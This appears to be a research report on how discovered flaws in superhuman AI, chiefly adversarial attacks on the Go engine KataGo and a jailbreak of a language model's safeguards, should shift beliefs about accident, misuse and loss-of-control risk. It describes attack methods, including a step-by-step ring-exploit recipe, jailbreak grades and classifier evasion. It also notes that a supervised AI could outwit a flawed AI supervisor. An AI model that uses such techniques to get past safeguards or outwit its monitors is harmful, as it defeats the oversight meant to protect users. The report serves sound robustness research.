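# How Discovered Flaws in Superhuman AI Systems Change Beliefs About Risk

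## What a flaw, an exploit and a jailbreak are, and which beliefs they can change

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at a task and still fail at it in ways that people can discover, repeat and use. The best Go and chess programs have such weaknesses, and so do the safeguards around the most capable language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People disagree about what these discoveries imply for the risks of AI, partly because they use the word "flaw" for events that have little in common.

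Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, repeatedly beat programs of a kind that the best professionals would struggle to beat once in a hundred games. The other case concerns Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards and led it to point out software vulnerabilities.

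The Go programs' losses were performance failures, since the programs played badly at the task their makers built them for. Fable 5 did competent work for its users, but the barrier that should have stopped it from doing that work failed, which is a safeguard failure.

### Performance failures and safeguard failures

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. It uses "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives, and "misuse enablement" for an attack that gets round the owner's restrictions on its use.

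The quality of a system's output usually shows whether it has been exploited or jailbroken. A Go engine under attack makes blunders that a beginner could punish, whereas a language model may work about as well as before when its safeguards fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest Anthropic model they tested kept more than nine-tenths of its benchmark performance when users bypassed its safeguards, while the weakest lost about a third. A successful jailbreak is therefore not evidence that a model is weak.

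Two Anthropic products show that a model's skills are separate from its safeguards. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they have the same underlying skills, but they differ in what a stranger can get them to do. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and offered it to the general public. It gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

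Many safeguards are themselves AI systems, so a performance failure in one of them can also be a safeguard failure for the product as a whole. Anthropic, for example, relies partly on classifiers, smaller automated systems that monitor interactions and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A prompt that gets past a classifier causes it to misclassify the content, much as a trick on the Go board causes an engine to misevaluate a position. Findings about game engines can therefore bear on the reliability of safeguards, even though nobody restricts what a Go program may do.

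### The terms

In this report, a flaw is a repeatable failure of a system in situations where its general skill would lead us to expect success. A single unlucky loss is not a flaw, and neither is failure at a task the system was never good at. An exploit is a procedure that reliably triggers a flaw to the user's advantage. Some flaws have no exploit because nobody knows how to cause the situations where they appear.

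Researchers have looked for exploits in game engines by training another program, called an adversarial policy, to beat one particular engine rather than to play well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time. The frozen copy could not learn from its defeats, and neither can most engines once people have downloaded them.

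Beating KataGo does not by itself reveal a flaw, because the winning program might simply be a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their adversary beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but most human amateurs could beat the adversary. A generally stronger player would not lose to amateurs, so the adversary must have been winning through a specific weakness in KataGo. The best-known weakness of this kind is that Go engines can misjudge a group of stones that forms a closed ring, and the cyclic exploit uses this to beat them.

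For language models the central term is jailbreak: a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A safeguard is any training, filter or monitoring that a developer adds to stop people from misusing a capable model. Jailbreaks differ greatly in reach. Anthropic sorts them into three grades:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company sets its classifiers to refuse some of these on purpose, as a safety margin.
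- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

Other sources define "universal" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well different companies' models resist attack, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one of the areas of misuse tested. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack universal if it works across a range of separate queries. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak in a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition they used.

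### What "superhuman" has meant

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, takes "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans at a task. Chess offers the clearest case because it has a numerical scale of strength, the Elo rating. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best human and about 3700 for the best engines. On the standard Elo formula, a player who trails by *d* points can expect to score

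1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 863 points gives the human about 0.7 points from a hundred games. The figure is rough, since engines now earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but it conveys the size of the gap. In fields such as radiology, which have no common scale, the word is much harder to pin down.

A rating is an average over the opponents a player happens to meet. It also reduces strength to a single number, which works well only when whoever beats a strong player would beat a weaker one too. An adversarial policy can beat a strong player and still lose to a weaker one. Suppose an engine loses every game in which a certain pattern appears, and the pattern appears by chance in one ordinary game out of ten thousand. Those losses are too rare to show in any rating, but an opponent who knows how to produce the pattern at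 will wins every game.

Game theory has an exact measure for this. The exploitability of a player is the gap between what the best possible opponent could achieve against that player and what the same opponent could achieve against perfect play:

exploitability of *p* = max over opponents *q* of *u*(*q*, *p*) − *v*

Here *u*(*q*, *p*) is the average result of opponent *q* against player *p*, and *v* is the value of the game, the result *q* would get if both sides played perfectly. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Go has around 10^172 possible states, so nobody can compute a player's exploitability or play perfectly. An adversarial policy provides a lower bound on exploitability. If one opponent wins 90% of its games against an engine, the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

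So every existing Go engine has weak spots, even if it is far better than human players. Wang and colleagues said this before describing their attack. They also had reason to expect the weak spots to be hard to find, because an engine that trains by playing against itself should find the easy ones and learn to avoid them. The surprise was how little skill a person needed to use what they found.

People close to the work have since qualified the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who heads the research group behind the attacks, says the team now prefers "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

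### The beliefs at stake

Wu's phrase separates two properties that people tend to estimate together. Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up in unusual situations or against a deliberate opponent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, defines robustness more narrowly, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The broader sense is more useful here because it includes failures that endanger nobody, such as a Go engine's blunders.

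Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They treat several sources of harm separately, and three of these are relevant to flaws.

Accident danger is the danger that a trusted system will fail and cause harm, as when a doctor follows bad advice from a medical program. It increases with how much people overestimate the system's reliability. A mediocre system may therefore cause fewer accidents than an excellent one if people double-check only the mediocre one.

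Misuse danger is the danger that people will use a system to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks. It comes from systems that work well. It depends on what the system can do, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

Loss-of-control danger is harm from a system that acts against human control, in the worst case with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

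One discovery can move these estimates by different amounts and in different directions. The cyclic exploit is almost no evidence against KataGo's strength in ordinary play, but it is strong evidence against its robustness. A jailbreak barely changes the estimate of a model's capability but lowers the estimate of its safeguards, which raises misuse danger if the model can do something harmful that attackers could not easily do without it. It is unclear whether a flaw raises or lowers the risk of loss of control. People may find it easier to outwit a system with blind spots, but developers also propose to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and a supervisor with blind spots is easier for the supervised system to outwit. Someone who says a flaw made them "less worried about AI" therefore hasn't specified which belief changed.

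### How evidence changes a belief

Probability theory has a rule for how far an observation should move a belief, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before an observation, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy.

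If the prior odds that a patient is sick are 1 : 4, and 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy patients test positive, the likelihood ratio for a positive test is 3 : 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of (1 × 3) : (4 × 1) = 3 : 4, so a patient who tests positive is sick with probability 3/7, or about 43%.

The positive result more than doubles the probability that the patient is sick, from 20%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy. The probability isn't higher because 30% of healthy people also test positive. Someone who heard only that the test detects 90% of cases would probably guess a much higher figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If 90% of healthy people also tested positive, the ratio of the two rates would be 1 and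 the result wouldn't change the probability at all.

In the same example, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1 : 7, and lowers the probability of sickness to about 3%. If a positive result raises a probability, a negative one must lower it. So anyone who thinks that discovering a flaw should increase concern about AI must also accept that a thorough search that finds none should reduce it, at least slightly.

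How much an observation changes a belief also depends on how it is described. "This Go engine has a weakness somewhere" was certain to be true whatever one believed about AI, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should change no one's beliefs about AI. "An amateur can learn the weakness and win with it" was far from certain, and it can greatly change the beliefs of someone who had assumed that great skill brings robustness, though people who never assumed this have less to revise.

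Observers hold three views of the discovered flaws, which differ in the likelihood ratio they assign between "advanced AI is very dangerous" and "it is not". Some put the ratio below 1 because they think systems that an amateur can fool are less capable than they seemed, and so less able to do serious harm. Others, including Gleave and colleagues, put it above 1 because they think people will give important work to systems whose competence nobody has verified and which "may still fail in surprising ways". A third group puts it close to 1 because they would expect to find such flaws in both dangerous and harmless systems.

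## How Go engines were beaten and how far the weakness was repaired

How surprising the Go result is depends on what the attackers had to work with and whether anyone could repair the weakness once it was public. Knowing a few rules of Go makes both points easier to follow.

### The rules that matter

The players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

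A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually do this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board. When two opposing groups without secure eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and a player who miscounts can lose a race that looked safe.

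A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Programs cannot negotiate, so researchers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each side's chance of winning. The program then searches ahead by trying promising moves and likely replies and running the network again on the resulting positions, as the engine's creator explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. This search plays better than the network alone, so KataGo trains the network to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger.

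Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Without search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimated that it was much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move for a later version.

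### What the attackers could do

During a game, the adversarial policy could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from training, when it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output. It could not read the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how KataGo plays. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access.

The adversary started from random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. A random player loses every game against KataGo and learns little, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of the engine. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a set level, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network rather than its own.

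The researchers also tracked how much computing power their attack used, because anyone with enough could train a better engine instead. Training KataGo had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. An attack had to use much less than that to count as a success.

### The win on a technicality

The first attack, which the team made public in November 2022, took about 20 chip-days of training, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones, which any human would have called dead, in the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules the scattered stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for the area around them and lost.

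Go players objected that KataGo had won these games under any rules people use. Some thought it deserved credit for playing the way its human users would want. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under computer rules and that they had set it to play by those rules in these games, so it should have avoided the trap.

A second objection, harder to answer, was that hardly anyone runs KataGo without search, and a small amount of search was enough to detect that passing would lose. When KataGo used eight visits a move, the standard form of the attack won only 15% of games. A form that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%, but it needed much more computation. The adversary had also trained only against KataGo without search, and its method did not carry over to normal settings. The attack had found a real failure in the network, but one that mattered little to anyone who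 used the whole program.

The team then removed the technicality by adding a rule to KataGo's code that prohibited passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this protected version, and the researchers trained a new one against it.

### The cyclic exploit

The new adversary found the weakness with closed rings of stones. It cost about 2,200 chip-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explanation of the attack for general readers, gives a recipe that a person can follow:

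1. Make a small living group inside the opponent's territory.
2. Let the engine surround it, so that the engine's stones close into a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to safety.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time. The engine often plays elsewhere instead of defending.
5. Capture the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

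The version of KataGo protected by an extra rule about passing lost all 1,048 games it played without search. The unprotected version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where it is well beyond any human, so the rule had not caused the weakness. More search helped, but slowly. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

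The adversary was still not a good Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, played it twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The test was flawed because the adversary predicted Wang's moves as if Wang were KataGo. The researchers doubt that it would have won with better predictions, since it did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

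### From a program's trick to a human one

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. By February 2023 Pelrine had beaten JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, in 14 games out of 15. The ring attack also worked in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, meaning it had nine extra stones on the board before play began. With that head start, a top human would almost certainly beat any opponent.

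Pelrine is a strong amateur. According to the explanation for general readers, his rank is comparable to an international master's in chess, and those readers probably could not do the same. A player needs sound basic skills to use the exploit but does not need to be anywhere near KataGo's level.

Readers of that explanation disagreed about who deserved credit for beating KataGo. One compared the attack to having a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and querying it millions of times to find a winning line. This reader thought that at some point the credit should go to the computer. The explanation's author answered that people have always prepared for opponents with outside help, and that nobody could memorise a full tree of winning moves, so Pelrine had to grasp a general idea and apply it to new positions, which is what learning a strategy normally means. The author also doubted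 that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

The second answer seems more important. Heavy preparation explains how the team found the weakness, but not why such a simple one existed. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring problem before.

### Whether other engines share the weakness

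Without retraining, the adversary did much worse against two other superhuman engines, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Some readers concluded from these figures that the weakness was mostly specific to KataGo.

One of the researchers replied that, by the Elo formula, a player who scores 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3828, should be rated about 3245, among the best 250 players in the world. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, so the same score against them should indicate an even better player. But the attacker loses to novices, and it won its few games against these engines with the ring attack.

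The rates were probably low because the adversary was so closely fitted to KataGo's play. Pelrine, who could adapt, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. Wu tested ELF, Leela Zero and MiniGo on particular ring positions and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did.

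Keeping a system private may not protect it, because an attacker who needs a copy of an engine to discover the exploit can use a different engine from the one they want to beat.

### Wu's explanation

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu set out a theory of the failure that starts from the network's design. These engines used convolutional networks, which process the board in a series of layers. At each layer, the values for a point depend only on that point and the points immediately around it, so information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers.

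Suppose such a network has to count the liberties of a long chain of stones running from west to east. A simple method is to keep a running total. If a total of three reaches a stone from the east, and that stone has one empty point to its north, a total of four passes on to the west. Another total travels in the opposite direction, and together the two give the right number for the chain. The method also works for chains that branch, because only one path connects any two stones.

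In a ring, a running total of liberties can travel back to where it started. The total doesn't record which liberties it already includes, so the network may add the same ones again on each circuit. A ring with five liberties left might register as having ten or fifteen. The engine would then treat a group about to be captured as safe and play elsewhere. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine to explore connected places and forget to mark the ones already visited, so the routine works on branches but fails on loops.

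Training would correct the error if it caused enough losses, but Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. A correct method of counting would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and it would barely improve ordinary play. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

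Wu was more than 70% confident that this was the right kind of explanation, even if the details were wrong. The best evidence came from edited positions. Breaking the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded removes KataGo's misjudgement, whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the group inside. KataGo also solves other problems that involve inner liberties, as long as there is no large ring. Some evidence supported the role of rarity too. After KataGo's training began to include a few tenths of a percent of games with rings already on the board, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

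Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal activity and found a pattern compatible with this. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places at the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the activity in those same places. These results tie the failure to the ring, but they do not show that the network was counting liberties twice.

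The telephone comparison is a simplification, because KataGo's network was never limited to passing information between neighbouring points. According to Wu's own account of the design, Wu had added components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer, though these might not help the network trace a particular ring. The stronger test was to build an engine without a convolutional network and see whether the weakness disappeared.

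### Three attempts at repair

Tseng and colleagues ran that test along with two others. They considered Go a good place to look for a repair because the engines are far better than people, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. They wanted an engine that would not make losing blunders a human would avoid, that would take a lot of computing power to train an adversary against, and that could use extra search to overcome any remaining weaknesses.

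Since December 2022, the KataGo project's own defence has been to start a small share of training games from positions in which the ring attack is already under way. The share began at 0.08% and grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variations of the attack.

Another defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

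The remaining defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board to each other. The resulting program was the first of its kind to play at a professional level. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

The table gives the win rates of attacks on each version. The figures for 2022 and May 2023 are from Wang and colleagues, the 27% is from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

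| Version attacked | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
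| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added to training | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers used different amounts of computing power against each version, so comparing the rows does not reliably show progress or decline. Each win rate is also only a lower bound on how often that version can be beaten.

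#### Training on known positions

Training on ring positions worked well against the attack that prompted it. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days, and it started to win again with a slightly different form of the same exploit. KataGo's developer added positions from later attacks in February 2024, but another adversary then succeeded with a bigger, oblong ring.

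The gift attack was new. It depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could take one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo was vulnerable even though it had trained with superko rules and its network's input marks the moves they make illegal. The adversary took 6% as much computing power to train as its target. Because the blunder is only a few moves deep, more search protects against it better than against the ring attacks.

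#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The arms race produced an engine that beat every earlier adversary in the series almost every time, given a modest amount of search. Every adversary used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person would find these variations about equally easy to handle, yet KataGo's training on one kind did not reliably carry over to the next.

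The strongest evidence for the defence is the 4% win rate in the table. An adversary trained from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the engine's compute, won most games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the undefended KataGo had lost nearly every game. However, the last adversary in the series, trained with about 26% of the engine's compute, kept winning even at 65,536 visits, so the defence increased the compute needed for a successful attack but did not rule one out.

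#### A different kind of network

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games, at 512 visits, to the original adversary, which had not been trained against any similar network. So the weakness does not require a convolutional network. Wu had said in 2023 that a transformer might or might not have the same problem. The results are more consistent with the part of the theory about rare examples than with the part about messages between neighbours.

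Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an engine that trains only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its errors. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

Play against the same engine gave evidence that hand-made repairs can work. One of the professionals, Ryan Li, opened with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that earlier engines were known to misplay. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to fix this, but the transformer had not, and the old weakness seems to have reappeared. A corner sequence has a limited number of variations, so a developer can cover most of them. Rings are harder to cover this way because they can be almost any size and shape and can occur anywhere on the board.

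#### What the repairs cost each side

In the nine-round series, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. But a defender has to cover every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more training of this kind would eventually make KataGo require too much computing power to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or letting the engine keep learning while an opponent probes it.

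### How things stand in 2026

KataGo has kept improving at Go. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games to the current run. KataGo's defences have also improved. In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

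Wu nevertheless calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Capturing races vary in the number of liberties, whether the groups share them, the size of the eyes and how many groups are involved. Any of these variations can also occur with a ring. Hand-made examples can cover most combinations, but some arrangement will always be missing, and the network may fail on it. Wu contrasts the network with people, who often understand the idea after a few examples.

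Wu is also less definite about the cause than in 2023, saying that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. The interview also includes a related explanation, based on eyes instead of liberties. A false eye will not keep a group alive, and players use a rule of thumb to recognize one. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for a group that loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false but the group lives. A network that has learned only the usual pattern will misjudge such a group, as human beginners do.

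In the summer of 2026 KataGo adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, says the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither the announcement nor KataGo's training site mentions ring attacks. The earlier vision transformer failed, which is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem. But that program had learned only from its own games, while KataGo's training data includes years of ring positions.

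The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. Today's KataGo very probably resists the attacks of 2022 and 2023. How often it would lose to a new adversary trained against it is an open question, but so far, whenever the researchers have trained a new adversary against a version of KataGo, that version has lost a substantial share of its games at superhuman settings.

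## The view that flaws show AI to be less capable and so less dangerous

Some people who heard about the ring attack concluded that AI was less of a threat than it had seemed. They reasoned that the flaw shows that the engine's competence is shallow, and that a system with shallow competence can do less harm. Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to comment on the result, accepted the point about competence but rejected the conclusion about harm.

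### From a flaw to shallow competence

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticized deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. KataGo and today's language models were both built with it. In *David beats Go-liath*, written when news of Pelrine's win broke in February 2023, Marcus recalled doubting whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, "really and deeply understood Go". He had also wondered how it would cope with strange styles of play that were missing from its training. Pelrine's games seemed to confirm his doubts. Marcus saw the same weakness in driverless cars that fail in unusual situations and in the bizarre errors of chatbots. He pointed out that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network and does not imply "conceptual depth".

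Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper on the attack, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines" (Waters 2023). He thinks the systems understand only the kinds of situation they have already encountered, and cannot generalise in ways that people find easy.

Seven years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*, Russell had called AlphaGo's first win against Lee further evidence that the core techniques of deep learning are "surprisingly powerful". That is compatible with his later remark, because a technique can be powerful in situations like those it was trained on and unreliable elsewhere.

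There is strong evidence that Go engines have only a shallow competence in ring positions, but weaker evidence that the same is true of deep learning in general. KataGo is a fairly small network that learned one game, mostly by playing against itself, and a system with broader training might have different gaps.

### From shallow competence to less danger

Some press reports treated the flaw as reassuring. Thubron opened *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, by telling readers that they need not worry about AI "dominating all aspects of our lives just yet", but gave no argument for this.

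Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), called the Go result "some evidence against the 'scaling hypothesis'" in a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* (Kosoy, 2023). The scaling hypothesis is the idea that existing methods, given enough data and computing power, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. Kosoy thought the result suggested that deep learning still lacked something important.

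A reader raised the usual objection that an AI system could take over the world without being robust to every trick. Someone, apparently Kosoy, replied that the evidence was inconclusive, but that if an amateur can fool the engine, this is a sign that deep learning is probably worse than human intelligence in some way that will show up elsewhere too. That would reduce the risk, though "maybe not to 0", and weaken the case for the more dramatic takeover scenarios.

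Because this argument reaches danger only by way of a claim about deep learning, even good evidence for the claim may change the estimate of danger very little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that deep learning does or does not lack something essential. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if it does and 30% if it does not, which makes 20% overall. Suppose also that the Go result is twice as probable if something is missing. The probability that something is missing then rises from 50% to 67%, and the estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 17%:

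(2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 30%) ≈ 17%

The numbers are invented. Someone who thought systems with gaps were just as dangerous as systems without them would use the same figure for both, and their estimate would not change.

Marcus thought that shallow systems could be more dangerous in some respects. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he described the risk from "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and connect to other software. He argued that harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes from access. He wrote, "A single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". In this report's terms, he expected more accidents and more misuse.

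On loss of control, Marcus was closer to Kosoy. He did not think language models had much to do with AGI, and he did not see rapidly self-improving machines as an immediate possibility. In a June 2023 interview carried by Taipei Times (2023), he said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". But his stated reason was that the scenarios were not concrete, and he also worried that people were building systems they could not control well.

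Russell did not find the flaw reassuring either. CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, posted the attack team's account of the work on its website. That account, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, describes the result as "concerning" for future AI systems.

### Whether people can be fooled in the same way

Kosoy was surprised that a person could learn to exploit a weakness in KataGo "without colossal effort", but not that it had such weaknesses, since researchers had found them in many neural networks. People often defend deep learning by arguing that human brains might turn out to have similar weaknesses if anyone could test them as thoroughly. Kosoy could imagine some very strange sequence of moves that would disable a Go professional, perhaps by causing a seizure, but found it hard to believe that another person could easily learn such a sequence.

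Several readers found it easier to believe that human experts have similar exploitable flaws. One imagined a program that plays a professional on a particular day, then travels back in time and plays the same person again, millions of times. A weaker player who studied the games might well discover a mistaken idea that the professional had never noticed. Others pointed to con artists and stage magicians, who learn reliable ways of fooling people and teach them to each other. A defender of Kosoy's view answered that people already have strong incentives to find such tricks, yet no magician can win at Go by confusing an opponent through the moves alone. The defender conceded that resetting a champion's memory after every game might eventually reveal such a trick.

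The time-travel example shows why it is hard to tell whether people have similar flaws. The attackers could train against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, and nobody can do that to a person. So the lack of known cases in people is weak evidence that there are none.

Kosoy also argues that even if an easy way to fool a professional existed, the professional "probably wouldn't fall for it twice". An engine would keep falling for it until somebody retrained it on many games against the attack, and attackers could then find a different one. One reader replied that people also fail to learn from bad experiences, and gave abusive relationships as an extreme case. That is true, but the contrast still holds in Go, where a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation.

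Kosoy's account of retraining has held up well. Kosoy anticipated, by more than a year, the pattern of repairs and new attacks that *Adversarial policies in Go* reports.

Learning slowly from examples might be a permanent limit of deep learning, or it might disappear in larger systems. One reader cited a graph from the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, in which bigger models learned more from the same amount of text. Someone more sceptical replied that this was only weak evidence, and that a convincing demonstration would be a language model that learned to play superhuman Go and recovered quickly when somebody found a way to beat it.

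Even if an AI system learns slowly, its developer can repair one copy and replace all the others, whereas each human player has to learn the lesson separately. A frozen engine can be much easier to fool twice than a person, but later versions may not be. How much the flaw should reassure an opponent depends on how fast the developer responds and how well the repair covers variations.

### A missing concept that beginners have

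Another LessWrong reader, a fairly strong amateur Go player, thought the engines were missing "a fundamental aspect of the game". This reader suggested that intuition and some looking ahead are enough for most positions, but that a few require something more like a theorem. If two groups with 21 and 20 liberties are racing to capture each other, a person who knows that the group with more liberties wins can tell the result at once, but a program that has to search must look about 40 moves ahead. The engines may have learned such rules only approximately.

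This is the best argument for calling the competence shallow, because counting liberties is one of the first things a beginner learns. The main reply, based on Wu's explanation, is that large rings are so rare that training hardly rewarded learning the exact rule. The flaw would then show what KataGo's training rewarded and be weaker evidence about what a neural network could learn from better examples. But people learn the exact rule without needing thousands of rings, so the rarity of large rings may explain the gap but doesn't show that it is unimportant.

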